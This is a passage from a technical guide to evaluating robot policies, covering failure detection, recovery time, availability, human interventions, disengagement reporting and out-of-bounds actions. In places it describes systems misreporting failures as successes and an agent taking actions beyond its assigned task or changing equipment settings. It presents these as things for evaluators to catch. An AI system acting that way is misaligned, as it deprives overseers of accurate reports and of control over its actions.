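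Some alarms come too early to be a response to anything the robot did. With π0-FAST in simulation, SAFE flagged 40% of the failures after the first step, presumably because it detected a task or starting position that the policy handles badly. Such an alarm is useful for refusing a task, but it doesn't show that the detector would flag a part slipping halfway through.

Podolinsky and colleagues count a failure as caught only if the alarm comes no later than its onset in the same episode. They argue that a detector trained on what happens after a failure learns to recognise robots that have already failed rather than those about to fail. When they trained their detector only on the steps before onset, it scored up to 30% higher than the best earlier learned detector on a combined measure of early detection on unseen tasks. SAFE's training labels every step of a failed episode as failing, including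 the normal ones at the start. Ma and colleagues instead had people mark the onset in a small share of the episodes, chosen because the detector was least certain about them. In a test of individual steps on unseen tasks, their detector reached an ROC-AUC of 90% with π0, compared with 77% for SAFE, but it did no better than SAFE with OpenVLA. Ma and colleagues ran all of these tests in simulation.

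The onset of a failure can be hard to define. A policy that keeps missing a grasp has no single moment of failure, so *SAFE* had annotators mark when they would have taken over. Deliberately triggered faults have a known onset, so they are best for measuring detection delay.

### Testing again after a change

Changing the policy can invalidate a detector even if the robot behaves better. A detector that uses the policy's internal activations learns what they mean in one network, and further training can change that meaning. *SAFE* trained and tested separate detectors for two versions of the same policy, built for different robots, because their activations were not comparable. A detector that uses only images or forces avoids this problem, but the new policy may fail in ways that the detector's training data did not include.

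Changes to the scene can also affect how well a threshold works. In simulation, Xu and colleagues raised a camera by 10 centimetres partway through the episode, and thresholds set from normal operation still worked well. On real robots, they crumpled the towel the robot had to fold and put an unfamiliar spatula beside it, or replaced a white towel with a green one. With thresholds set the same way, most detectors did worse, and some raised an alarm in nearly every episode, even successful ones. Xu and colleagues point out that many of those successes were slow or jerky, so some of the alarms may have reflected poor performance.

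Setting new thresholds from successful episodes in the changed scene helped, but someone has to collect those episodes for each new setting. If the change raises the scores of successful episodes, recalibration also raises the threshold, and the detector may miss failures it used to catch. The evaluator therefore has to remeasure the missed-failure rate as well as the false-alarm rate.

Rajaprakash and colleagues tried to prepare the detector by adding episodes with extra objects, cluttered backgrounds and reworded instructions to its training and calibration data. On the real arm, this raised the F1 score from 0.41 to 0.54 with π0 and from 0.75 to 0.81 with π0-FAST. They warn that the benefit may not extend to changes unlike those in the added episodes, and that the method does not restore the formal guarantee.

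The evaluator should retest the loader's detector after a policy update, a camera move or replacement, or the introduction of a new part type. A quick first check is to run the changed system until it has completed 100 tasks and count the alarms. If α is 10% and the old threshold still holds, 16 or more alarms would occur only about 4% of the time, so a count that high is a good reason to recalibrate. A low count shows only that false alarms are under control. To check whether the detector still catches failures, the evaluator needs failed episodes from the changed system.

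## Measuring recovery time after a fault

After an alarm, the line produces nothing until the system or a person fixes the fault. Recovery time runs from the onset of the fault to verified normal operation, regardless of which one restores it. Loaders A and B each failed ten times in 100 episodes, but B lost twelve times as much time per failure.

### The parts of one recovery

The event log for Loader B's episode 47 has enough detail to split one recovery into six parts.

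| Part | Begins | Ends | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Part slips in the gripper, 10:14:52.3 | Clamp alarm, 10:15:14.1 | 21.8 s |
| Stop | Clamp alarm | All motion ends, 10:15:14.7 | 0.6 s |
| Diagnosis | All motion ends | Technician opens the gate, 10:21:40 | 6 min 25.3 s |
| Restoration | Technician opens the gate | Technician closes the gate, 10:25:05 | 3 min 25 s |
| Restart | Technician closes the gate | Next episode starts, 10:26:50 | 1 min 45 s |
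| Verification | Next episode starts | Next part passes the outcome check, 10:28:06 | 1 min 16 s |
| Total | | | 13 min 13.7 s |

Diagnosis took almost half the total recovery time. This includes both the wait for a technician and the search for the cause, which the log doesn't separate because nobody recorded when the technician arrived. Separating them matters because a clearer error message would shorten only the search. Technicians could record their arrival by pressing a button at the gate.

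Verification ends when a part passes the outcome check, not when the technician presses reset. If the slipping part had bent a locating pin, the next part would have failed too, and the system would still have been recovering.

The next episode should have started at 10:15:24 but started at 10:26:50, so the line lost 11 minutes 26 seconds of production time. Recovery time is slightly longer because it also includes the end of the failed cycle and most of the next, productive one. An evaluator can use either figure but has to use the same one for every system.

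### Why the clock starts at the onset

Starting the clock at the alarm would shorten this recovery by only 3%, because the clamp jammed soon after the part slipped. The difference would be much larger if the clamp had closed on the slipped part, the loader had kept misplacing parts, and an inspector had noticed the bad welds two hours later. If a technician then fixed the loader in five minutes, a clock started when the inspector noticed the welds would show a five-minute recovery, even though the line had run about 86 cycles with a faulty loader.

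Measuring recovery time from the alarm also gives a slow fault detector the same score as a fast one. At Three Mile Island, this method would have left out the more than two hours in which coolant escaped through the stuck valve.

When nobody can determine exactly when a fault began, the evaluator should report the recovery time as a range. For example, if the last good part passed inspection at 9:00 and an inspection at 9:30 found a bad one, the fault began between those times.

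### Recovery by the system and by people

Evaluators also need to label each recovery by whether the system alone, a person working remotely, or a person at the machine restored operation. Suppose Loader A's six automatic recoveries each take 20 seconds, and the four faults that a person clears each take two minutes. The mean recovery time is then one minute, even though none of the recoveries took one minute.

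Separate averages for faults cleared by people and by the system can also mislead. Suppose people clear eight easy faults in 2 minutes each and two hard ones in 10 minutes each, an average of 3.6 minutes. An update then lets the loader clear the easy faults itself in 30 seconds each. People now average 10 minutes per fault, although total recovery time has fallen from 36 minutes to 24. The evaluator should therefore report recovery times for all faults together and for each group, plus the share of faults that the system cleared alone. Operator minutes are a separate measure, since a technician may work for only a few minutes of a long stoppage.

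### Typical and slow recoveries

Loader B lost 120 minutes to its ten faults. Suppose it lost 5 minutes to each of eight faults, about 11 to the one in the log, and about 69 to the remaining one. The mean loss per fault would be 12 minutes and the median 5.

The mean is the right figure for estimating total lost production, while the median shows what staff usually face. Upper percentiles matter to the rest of the factory because a later station with a ten-minute stock of parts can keep working through the eight short stoppages but not the other two. Estimating these percentiles takes a lot of data, since an evaluator has to record 59 recoveries to have a 95% chance of seeing even one slower than the 95th percentile.

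### Availability

Availability is the share of time in which the system is able to work. It combines two averages:

mean time between failures (MTBF) = total running time / number of failures

mean time to recovery (MTTR) = total recovery time / number of failures

availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

Each loader ran for 140 minutes, including failed cycles, and failed ten times, so each has an MTBF of 14 minutes. If recovery time is the time lost per fault, Loader A's availability is 14/15, or 93%, and Loader B's is 14/26, or 54%.

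Some engineers include repair time in mean time between failures (MTBF), while others count only running time. If a machine has an MTBF of one hour and takes 6 minutes to recover, its availability is 90% under the first definition (54 of every 60 minutes) and 90.9% under the second (60 of every 66 minutes). Suppliers should state on their data sheets which definition they use.

A machine that fails more often can still have higher availability. For example, machine D, which fails after every 20 minutes of running and needs 1 minute to recover, has higher availability than machine C, which fails after every hour and needs 6 minutes to recover.

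| | Machine C | Machine D |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | 60/66 = 90.9% | 20/21 = 95.2% |
| Failures in an eight-hour shift | 7.3 | 22.9 |
| Minutes lost in a shift | 44 | 23 |

D is still worse if each failure does enough harm besides the lost time. It saves about 21 minutes a shift but has almost 16 more failures, so its advantage disappears once the additional harm from each failure equals 1 minute 20 seconds of lost production. Scrapping one part and repeating an 84-second cycle already exceeds that.

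D is also worse for long jobs that have to start again after a fault, such as a laboratory run that loses its sample. If faults occur at random at a constant rate, a job that needs L uninterrupted minutes takes on average

(MTBF + MTTR) × (e^(L/MTBF) − 1)

minutes. For a one-hour job, this gives 113 minutes on C and 401 on D. And if a person has to enter the cell after every failure, D exposes people to the machine about three times as often.

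### Recoveries that never finish

Some recoveries have no end time. The shift may end before the system recovers, or the fault may break something that nobody can repair on the spot. Leaving these cases out makes the system look better than it is, because they are often the worst.

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, can include faults with no observed recovery. It treats an unrecoverable fault as having an infinite recovery time. If observation merely stopped too early, it treats the recovery time as censored, meaning it is known only to be longer than the time observed.

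Suppose a loader has five faults. It recovers from three of them after 1, 2 and 4 minutes. The shift ends 3 minutes into the fourth recovery, and the fifth fault destroys the fixture. The Kaplan–Meier method multiplies the share of faults still unresolved at each recovery:

- after 1 minute, four of five remain: 80%
- after 2 minutes, three of those four remain: 80% × 3/4 = 60%
- after 4 minutes, one of the two still under observation remains: 60% × 1/2 = 30%.

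The estimated share of faults from which the loader recovers therefore levels off at 70%. The median recovery time is 4 minutes, when the share resolved first passes half. The ordinary mean is infinite, so analysts use a restricted mean, which caps each recovery time at a chosen limit. With a 10-minute limit, the restricted mean is 4.8 minutes. The three finished recoveries alone average 2 minutes 20 seconds.

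The method assumes that a censored recovery would have taken about as long as other recoveries that were still unfinished at that point. This is reasonable when the recovery is censored because the shift ends, but not when a technician takes over because the loader is stuck. To measure unaided recovery, the evaluator should record such a takeover as an infinite recovery time. To measure overall recovery time, the evaluator keeps timing until the technician has finished.

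### Time-to-success curves in PhAIL

Arkhangelskiy applied survival analysis to whole operations in PhAIL. Four policies, all trained on the same 449 demonstrations, controlled a Franka arm that moved wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. The clock for each item started at the previous successful placement, so an item's time included any recovery in which the arm fumbled it and picked it up again.

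An item's time counted as infinite if the arm lost it outside the workspace, left it on the table at the end, or triggered a safety stop while handling it. Timeouts counted as censored, because the policy was still working when the test ended. A curve for each policy shows the share of items placed within a given time. It levels off below 100% when the policy permanently loses items.

The headline score divides a remote human operator's restricted mean time by the policy's, with a limit of 240 seconds, and averages the ratio over the four objects. In May 2026 the results were:

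| | Restricted mean time per item (95% interval) | Headline score | Items lost outside the workspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 10.5 s (10.3–10.8) | 100% | not given |
| π0.5 | 77.7 s (69.2–87.0) | 13.8% | 4.2% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 77.2 s (69.0–86.4) | 13.3% | 3.5% |
| ACT | 100.9 s (85.8–117.6) | 10.5% | 5.7% |
| SmolVLA | 165.8 s (147.0–185.6) | 6.4% | 4.9% |

The test could not distinguish π0.5 from GR00T. ACT comes third in the table but first on another measure, the chance that a randomly chosen placement by the policy is faster than one by the person. That chance is 13.4% for ACT, 10.0% for π0.5 and 9.5% for GR00T. ACT placed some items quickly but fell behind on the rest. The safety-stop rates are less certain because Arkhangelskiy gives two sets. SmolVLA's rate is 18.6% of episodes in the main results and 12.2% in an appendix. PhAIL accepts new submissions, so its public leaderboard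 may have changed since May.

Comparing whole curves can also show differences that a single success rate misses. Arkhangelskiy compared policies by the largest vertical gap between their curves, averaged over the four objects. With 25 episodes per object, this test detected the difference between GR00T and ACT at least 80% of the time. Comparing success rates at 30 or 60 seconds did not reach that level even with 30 episodes. Arkhangelskiy's broader claim, that tests of success rates need about 30 times as many episodes, is less convincing because it assumes a 5-point difference in success, whereas the curves for the closest policies were 12 to 18 points apart at their widest.

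Treating timeouts as censored probably makes the policies look somewhat better than they are. Items in the same episode tended to take similar times (correlation of about 0.7), so an episode that timed out was probably slow, and its unfinished item would probably have been slow too. Timeouts ended most episodes, so this choice affects much of the data.

PhAIL also defines a mean time between failures or assists:

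MTBF/A = restricted mean time / share of items not placed within the limit

Suppose two policies each lose 10% of their items. The first places each remaining item in 10 seconds, and the second takes 40. With a limit of 240 seconds, their restricted means are 33 and 60 seconds, and their MTBF/A values are 330 and 600 seconds. The slower policy looks almost twice as reliable, although it loses the same share of items. The limit contributes 240 seconds to each MTBF/A value, which is why Arkhangelskiy found that the measure rises when the limit is longer. For a production line, failures per 1,000 parts are easier to interpret.

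The headline score leaves out reset, recovery and intervention time between operations, so a policy that needs ten minutes of help after each lost battery scores the same as one that needs ten seconds. The same curves would work for recovery if an evaluator measured the time from fault onset to verified normal operation.

### How well policies recover by themselves

A standard test starts from a tidy scene, so it reveals little about whether a policy that rarely makes mistakes can correct them. *RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead started policies in the middle of a failure. In simulated episodes that had gone wrong, three annotators marked the point after which the robot never recovered. The simulator then replayed the actions up to that point and handed control to the policy under test, with the original instruction and a full new allowance of steps.

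The table shows the results for 200 disturbed states on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated household tasks.

| Policy | Success from standard starts | Success from disturbed states |
|---|---|---|
| UnifoLM | 98.8% | 48.0% |
| Cosmos-Policy | 97.8% | 52.1% |
| Fast-WAM | 96.8% | 54.0% |
| π0.5 | 94.2% | 64.4% |
| Being-H0.5 | 91.7% | 46.8% |
| π0 | 85.2% | 37.8% |

UnifoLM had the highest success rate from standard starts but recovered much less often than π0.5, so a buyer who chose by success rate would have missed the policy that was best at correcting errors.

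The percentages don't predict how many faults a policy would recover from in production. Li and colleagues kept only states from which four reference policies succeeded in 2 to 18 of 20 attempts, which excludes very easy and nearly impossible cases. The annotators also dropped moments from which the original policy soon recovered. Most of the 200 LIBERO test states came from random disturbances to the robot's movements, and only 42 came from policies' own errors.

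Recovery also depended on the stage of the task. On RoboTwin, a second simulated benchmark, the LingBot-VA policy recovered in 86% of cases where the arm was badly positioned while approaching an object, but in only 22% of cases where the error occurred during placement. The loading arm's most harmful failures also occur during placement, so its evaluator should report recovery separately for each stage.

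*CARE* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to improve recovery. The system divides a task into short stages and checks the 3D positions of the gripper, object and target whenever the gripper opens or closes. If something is out of place, the system gives the policy a corrective instruction, such as to grasp the object again. It can repeat a failed stage up to a set number of times.

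They tested it on 36 kinds of simulated failure. Easy failures, such as a missed grasp, usually need one correction, while hard ones, such as a tipped object or an occupied target, need several steps or both arms. With CARE, π0's recovery rate rose from 38.8% to 57.2% on easy failures and from 15.8% to 21.2% on hard ones. Both versions were trained on the same corrective examples, so the gain came from the checks and instructions. More than half of the gain on easy failures came from one of the five tasks, lifting a pot, where the rate rose from 30% to 78%.

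On a real two-armed robot, CARE raised π0's average success over four tasks from 30.8% to 50.0%, with 100 trials per task. These rates cover whole tasks from normal starts, so they include episodes in which nothing went wrong.

The two recovery tests also stop at different points. Li and colleagues required the policy to finish the original task, while Xiao and colleagues required only that it return to a state from which the task could continue. Both count recoveries within a step limit but don't report how long they took, so readers can't calculate availability from the results.

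Product announcements can leave out recovery. Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) reports that the company's robot model succeeded in 46.2% of 1,200 episodes on the RoboLab-120 benchmark, but gives no recovery rate or recovery time. A buyer would have to ask for the timed record of each fault.

### When trying again makes things worse

The simplest form of recovery is to let the policy try again. On RoboTwin, Li and colleagues had four policies retry from states in their own failed episodes, and the policies succeeded in only 15% to 20% of attempts. The best other policy succeeded in 58% to 70% of attempts from the same states. Part of the gap is a selection effect, because each state was one where the original policy had already failed and the others had not. But the same selection applies on a real line, where a retry happens only after the policy has failed.

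Further retries may add little. Three retries would clear 44% of faults if each succeeded independently 17.5% of the time, but only 17.5% if the policy clears the same faults every time and never the others. The evaluator can tell these cases apart by recording the success rate of the first, second and third retries separately.

A retry saves time on average if it takes less than its chance of success multiplied by the time a technician would need. If the chance is 17.5% and a technician needs 12 minutes, the limit is about two minutes. Calling the technician before the first retry reduces the time lost if the retry fails.

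The risk of damage can set a stricter limit on retries. A loader that pushes again on a jammed part may bend the locating pin. Suppose calling a technician costs 1 unit and a bent pin costs 20. If we ignore time, a retry with a 17.5% chance of success is worthwhile only if it bends the pin in fewer than 0.9% of attempts. For steps that can't be repeated safely, such as dispensing a reagent, the system should not retry automatically unless a measurement shows that the first attempt had no effect.

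Changing the situation before trying again works better than repeating the same attempt. When Li and colleagues started π0.5 from a point 30 steps before the disturbed state, its success on LIBERO rose from 64.4% to 74.0%. Rewinding the simulation also returns every object to its earlier position. A real arm can back away and look again, but this doesn't put a dropped part back where it was. Handing control to a separately trained correction policy for 30 steps, without rewinding, raised success to 71.2%.

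A person who took control in the disturbed states succeeded in 82% of 50 cases, so human help didn't guarantee recovery either. If neither the system nor a person can restore the loader within a stated time, the procedure should require taking it out of service, and the evaluator should keep the fault in the results as an unfinished recovery.

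## Counting and interpreting human interventions

To measure how much human labour a system needs, evaluators have to count and time the interventions. Recovery time doesn't measure this labour. For example, a person who nudges a part into place during a normal cycle adds nothing to recovery time.

### Six classes of intervention

| Class | Example on the loading arm |
|---|---|
| Advice | The arm shows two similar brackets on a screen, and an operator picks the right one |
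| Remote correction | An operator at a desk moves the grasp point by 5 mm, and the policy continues |
| Takeover | An operator steers the arm with a joystick until the part sits on its pins |
| Physical reset | A technician picks a dropped part off the floor and returns it to the rack |
| Safety stop | Someone opens the gate, the arm halts, and a technician has to restart it |
| Maintenance | A technician replaces a bent locating pin |

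One event can involve several classes of intervention. If the arm bends a pin, a technician may stop the arm, remove the part and replace the pin. The evaluator should count this as one intervention, list all the actions and record the total time. The protocol needs a rule for when a new intervention begins, because five touches of the joystick within a minute could count as one takeover or five. For the loader, a new intervention could begin only after the arm has worked unaided for 30 seconds. The evaluator should count scheduled maintenance separately.

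*DelegationBench* (2026), a test of software agents, separates requests for approval from requests for missing facts because they call for different fixes. If a robot asks, "May I throw this part away?", clearer permissions could make the request unnecessary. If it asks, "Which bracket does this job need?", a better part scanner could supply the answer.

### Who began it and whether it was necessary

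Each record should show whether the system, an operator or a safeguard started the intervention. Twenty requests for help from the arm suggest that it often detects trouble, but it probably doesn't if operators started all twenty interventions, even when the total time is the same.

The evaluator also has to judge whether each intervention was necessary. A reviewer can watch the recording up to the moment the person acted and label the intervention "necessary", "unnecessary" or "unclear". In simulation, the evaluator can instead replay the episode without the intervention to see what happens. Unnecessary interventions should stay in the total, because they took up someone's time and the episode was no longer unaided.

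Two reviewers are better than one because people can disagree about whether an intervention is needed. In *DelegationBench*, raters judged whether an agent should carry out a proposed action. Their agreement on whether to intervene was only 0.54, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, and it fell to 0.44 when they also had to choose the kind of intervention. The raters read short descriptions of computer tasks, so agreement on robot videos could be higher or lower.

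### Assists and failures in SEMI E10

Makers of semiconductor equipment have dealt with the same problem for decades. SEMI, the industry's standards body, first published its E10 standard for measuring equipment reliability in 1986. Weidman (2009), in *Practical Reliability Engineering for Semiconductor Equipment*, sets out the definitions in an older edition. An assist is an unplanned interruption that meets three conditions:

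- a human operator or a host computer resumes the machine from outside
- nobody replaces any parts except specified consumables
- the machine then runs within its specifications.

Any other unplanned interruption is a failure. Returning a dropped part to the rack is therefore an assist, as is changing a worn suction cup if the manual lists it as a consumable, but replacing a bent locating pin is a failure. Some assists involve no human, since a host computer can restart the machine.

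Assists and failures together make up the interrupts. Dividing the same running time by each count gives the MTBF, a mean time between assists (MTBA) and a mean time between interrupts (MTBI), which are related by

1/MTBI = 1/MTBA + 1/MTBF

Suppose one of Loader B's ten stoppages required a new locating pin and the other nine were assists. Over 140 minutes of running, its MTBA is 15.6 minutes, its MTBF is 140 minutes and its MTBI is 14 minutes. The previous section gave B an MTBF of 14 minutes because it counted every failed episode as a failure. A supplier who quoted only the E10 MTBF of 140 minutes could truthfully claim a figure ten times as long.

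None of these figures includes the 25 nudges, because they did not interrupt the arm's motion. Evaluators of learned systems therefore need to count help given during operation as well as interruptions. PhAIL's time between failures or assists also leaves out such help when the item reaches the bin in time.

Weidman, formerly the reliability engineer at an equipment maker, also separated equipment problems from outside causes. A machine has failed if particles from the normal process stop its transport system, but not if a wrench left inside it does. By the same rule, a problem caused by oil on the sheet metal counts as a loader failure, but one caused by a forklift hitting the rack does not.

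The current edition of E10 dates from 2022. SEMI's summary of it lists mean time between failures and mean cycles between failures but not mean time between assists, so a purchase contract should specify the edition and include the definition it uses.

### Measures of human help

The table below applies the main measures to the two loaders. We assume people spent two minutes on each of A's four interventions. For B, we assume they spent four minutes on each of the ten failures and 12 seconds on each nudge, and that the nudges occurred in 25 different episodes.

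| | Loader A | Loader B |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 4 | 35 |
| Interventions per task | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Interventions per operating hour | 1.7 | 15 |
| Mean operating time between interventions | 35 min | 4 min |
| Operator minutes | 8 | 45 |
| Operator minutes per robot hour | 3.2 | 10.4 |
| Tasks completed, with or without help | 90% | 90% |
| Tasks completed without help | 90% | 65% |

Operating hours cover only the 140 minutes in which each arm was running, while robot hours also include stoppages. The choice of denominator matters most for an unreliable system. If the evaluator divided B's interventions by all 260 minutes, the rate would fall from 15 an hour to about 8, because the total includes the time B spent waiting for help. Staffing depends on operator minutes per robot hour, since people are on duty during stoppages too.

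Dividing operator time by output shows whether the machine saves labour. Loader B used 45 minutes of operator time for 90 parts, or 30 seconds per part. If a person can load a part by hand in 30 seconds, B saves no labour.

### Staffing a fleet of 30 robots

Suppose 30 robots each need two interventions an hour, and each intervention takes an operator 1.5 minutes. The fleet needs 30 × 2 × 1.5 = 90 operator minutes an hour, the full-time work of 1.5 people. That staffing would be enough only if each request arrived just as an operator became free.

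The Erlang C formula, which engineers developed for telephone exchanges, estimates how long requests wait when they arrive at random. Let a be the workload in people, here 1.5, and c the number of people on duty. Then

share of requests that wait = T / (S + T)

where S = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(c−1)/(c−1)! and T = (a^c / c!) × c/(c − a). For two people, S is 2.5 and T is 4.5, so 64% of requests wait. The mean wait over all requests is that share multiplied by 1.5 minutes and divided by c − a.

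| People on duty | Share of their time spent helping | Requests that wait | Mean wait | Robot minutes lost to waiting per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 64% | 1 min 56 s | 116 |
| 3 | 50% | 24% | 14 s | 14 |
| 4 | 38% | 7% | 3 s | 3 |

The formula assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate, but a robot that is waiting for help doesn't send another request. Allowing for this reduces the loss to about 56 minutes of robot time an hour with two people and 9 with three. A third person still saves about 47 minutes of robot time an hour, although each of the three will be idle about half the time. The factory also needs cover for breaks.

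Requests that share a cause are harder to handle. If a lighting change makes ten robots ask for help at once, and three people take exactly 1.5 minutes over each request, the last robot waits 4.5 minutes before anyone starts on its request. False alarms from failure detectors also add to the workload. Going to the robot usually takes longer than answering on a screen, so the 1.5-minute average has to be calculated from the real mix of interventions, including false alarms.

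### Why a low count can mislead

When a loader reports its failures as successes, nobody intervenes to correct them, so its intervention count is misleadingly low. The evaluator should therefore list every failed episode in which nobody intervened.

Operators miss failures too, especially when they watch many robots. An evaluator can estimate how many they miss by staging harmless faults without telling them. If operators respond to 14 of 20 staged faults and record 21 interventions for real ones, probably about 30 real faults needed intervention. The estimate assumes that real faults are as easy to notice as staged ones.

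People also give help that is never logged. Weidman warns that his company's field service reports understated unplanned maintenance. In *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), a field study of a street robot that displayed its uncertainty through a peephole, passers-by helped in 29 instances, and four people physically cleared its path. Help from a factory worker who straightens a part while walking past would not appear in an operator's log either, but overhead video would show it.

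Easy conditions lower the intervention count even if the system hasn't improved. Suppose a loader needs help with 1% of flat parts and 10% of curved ones. It will need 1.9 interventions per 100 tasks if 90% of the parts are flat, but 5.5 if half are. Evaluators should report the rate for each part type so a buyer can calculate the rate for a different mix.

Remote operation can hide human work almost completely. An operator in another building can steer the arm through a difficult grasp while a spectator sees a robot working alone. The log should record the source of every command that reaches the low-level controller. It should also record how long each remote session lasts, because two hours of continuous steering counts as only one takeover.

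### California's disengagement reports

Companies testing automated vehicles in California counted interventions under a loose definition. From 2014, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies with testing permits to report disengagements every year. The rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, covered cases in which the vehicle detected a failure of its technology and cases in which a person had to take control for safety. Companies also had to state whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger started each disengagement.

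The company decided whether safety had required a takeover. According to techyes' *California dmv self driving car disengagement report 2018*, a web copy of an older press article, a Cruise car ran a red light in San Francisco after its safety driver took control to avoid blocking a crosswalk. Cruise left the event out of its report because it judged that the driver had not acted out of concern for safety.

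California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for its 2026 regulations later described the rule more broadly, stating that companies had to report any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. The two readings can produce very different disengagement rates. Suppose two companies each drive 10,000 miles with 40 takeovers, ten of them required for safety. A company that reports all 40 has 250 miles per disengagement, while one that reports only the ten has 1,000.

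The reports also left out commercial operations under deployment permits, simulation, and testing on private roads or in other states. They covered more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) cautions that the reports are not designed for comparing companies.

On 28 April 2026, California adopted regulations that replace disengagement reporting. Companies will instead report system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking, collisions and miles travelled (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). A system failure counts when a malfunction or degradation prevents the vehicle from driving reliably and the test driver takes over in response, so precautionary takeovers no longer count.

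The duties depend on the permit type and whether the vehicle needs a driver, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Some provisions took effect immediately and others are being phased in. California DMV's *DMV Opens Second 15-Day Public Comment Period* (2026) had announced that the new reporting for test vehicles would start later than planned, so companies need to check the date for each duty.

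The new measures leave less to interpretation, though they lose some information. The February proposal defined hard braking as a drop in speed of at least 3 metres per second, at a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on roads with a limit of 35 miles an hour or more. Software can count such events without anyone having to judge motives. But a careful driver who takes over early may prevent both the hard braking and the system failure, leaving no record of the event in the data. An evaluator of a loading arm can avoid this loss by recording every intervention first, then judging in a separate column whether it was necessary.

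### Systems that ask for help

A robot that asks for help at the right moments can complete more tasks, but every question takes up someone's time. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) treats the decision as a comparison of expected costs. After a failure, the robot either carries out the repair that fits its own diagnosis or asks a person one question first. Let p be the probability that its diagnosis is right, W the extra cost of a wrong repair and K the cost of asking. A fraction w of the answers is wrong, and a fraction v leaves the robot to rely on its own diagnosis. The paper's cost equations then simplify to a rule, which is to ask when

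1 − p > (K + w × W) / [W × (1 − v)]

The numbers in the paper's worked example fit W = 10, K = 3, w = 5% and v = 15%. With these values, the robot should ask when its diagnosis is less than 59% likely to be right. When the diagnosis is 40% likely to be right, the average cost is 7.0 for acting and 5.4 for asking. At 80%, it is 3.0 for acting and 4.8 for asking. If K, the cost of asking itself, falls to 1, the threshold rises to 82%. If K rises to 6, the threshold falls to 24%, and at 10 the robot should never ask.

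The right number of requests for help therefore depends on how busy the staff are. If developers set a robot's threshold for requesting help while an idle technician is beside it, the robot will request help too often on a floor where every request joins a queue.

The rule also needs a reliable estimate of p. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* points out that asking whenever confidence is low can beat a fixed rule only if confidence predicts the robot's errors. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) warn that when a vision-language model chooses among a policy's proposed actions, its overconfident judgments can make performance worse. Asking can clear up an ambiguous instruction, but a policy that can't perform the movement needs a takeover or more training. Kim and colleagues call intervention triggered by uncertainty "immature" in long robotic tasks.

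Asking more questions doesn't always improve results. *PACT* (2026) compared several ways for a robot assistant to decide when to ask a clarifying question. One version reached high task accuracy but asked the most questions, and another asked often without a matching gain in accuracy. Two versions that had learned when to ask had strong accuracy with fewer questions.

An evaluator can measure this trade-off by running the same system at several thresholds. In the invented results below, each request takes an operator 1.5 minutes and each failure takes a technician 4 minutes.

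| When the loader asks | Requests per 100 tasks | Tasks completed | Operator minutes for requests and failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 90 | 40 |
| When very unsure | 5 | 93 | 35.5 |
| When slightly unsure | 20 | 95 | 50 |

The first five requests save labour because they prevent three failures. The next 15 prevent only two and take more time than they save, though they could still be worthwhile if a failure also ruins an expensive part.

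The kind of help matters as well as the amount. In *REALM* (Hagenow and Shah, 2025), a robot estimates how much its uncertainty would fall if a person chose between options, controlled part of the movement or took over completely, and weighs this against the person's effort. Choosing between two brackets takes a person a few seconds, so a loader that can resolve its uncertainty that way shouldn't request a takeover. The time saved would show up in operator minutes but not in a count of requests.

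### What companies disclose

Published figures from deployments mostly describe output. According to Market Business News, BMW reports that during a ten-month pilot in 2025, Figure's robot moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 operating hours and helped to build more than 30,000 cars. That is about 72 parts an hour, but the figures don't include a count of interventions. The published totals would be the same whether people intervened about 1,250 times, or once an hour, or never. Figure's target of no human pauses or resets during a shift is informative only if the company also publishes the share of shifts that met it.

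Some companies disclose that their robots need human help but don't say how much. 1X tells buyers of its home robot, NEO, that they can schedule an expert to supervise it remotely for unfamiliar or complicated tasks. To compare NEO with another robot, a buyer would need to know how many minutes the expert spends per completed task.

AGIBOT, a Chinese maker of humanoid robots, has proposed a measure that includes autonomy. PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback* gives the formula for this measure, called Worken:

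Worken = active robots × autonomous working hours × output efficiency ratio

The last term compares completed work with a benchmark for the task. AGIBOT defines the measure itself, so the result depends on which benchmark it chooses and what it counts as autonomous.

Suppose the fleet of 30 robots runs for eight hours at an efficiency ratio of 0.75. With no interventions, it scores 180. If each robot needs two 1.5-minute interventions an hour, with no waiting, it loses 24 minutes of autonomous work over the eight hours, and the fleet's score falls to 171. The drop is only 5%, but people have spent 12 hours helping the robots. Worken subtracts the robots' lost time but not the operators' wages, so a buyer should ask for operator hours separately.

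## Measuring out-of-bounds actions

An operator who sees a part land correctly on its pins has no reason to intervene, even if the arm swung past the gate too fast on the way. Intervention counts, like the success rate, therefore miss many out-of-bounds actions. To find them, the evaluator has to check the whole recording of each episode against the operating limits.

### Classes of breach

| Class | Loading arm | Laboratory instrument |
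|---|---|---|
| Space | The elbow comes within 200 mm of the gate | A microscope tip travels off the sample and onto its mount |
| Speed and force | The gripper presses a part down with 120 newtons against a limit of 80 | A probe presses hard enough to scratch the sample |
| Equipment settings | The system raises the clamp pressure | An agent sets a voltage above the approved maximum |
| Order of steps | The arm enters the fixture before the clamps open | A pipetting robot dips a used tip into a clean reagent |
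| Outside the assigned task | The arm rearranges the parts in the rack | An agent asked to analyse an image starts a new scan |

An action outside the assigned task counts as out of bounds even if it breaks no numerical limit and does no harm, because nobody assessed its risks. Evaluators can detect such actions by listing the objects, areas and commands that the task needs and flagging the use of anything else.

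One mistake can cause several breaches. If the arm enters the fixture too early and hits a clamp, the evaluator can count one event under "order of steps" and record the collision as its consequence.

### Attempted and executed breaches

Commands that a safeguard blocks also count as out-of-bounds actions, but the evaluator should list them separately from executed breaches, which are the ones the whole system failed to prevent. The number of blocked commands shows how much the policy depends on the safeguard.

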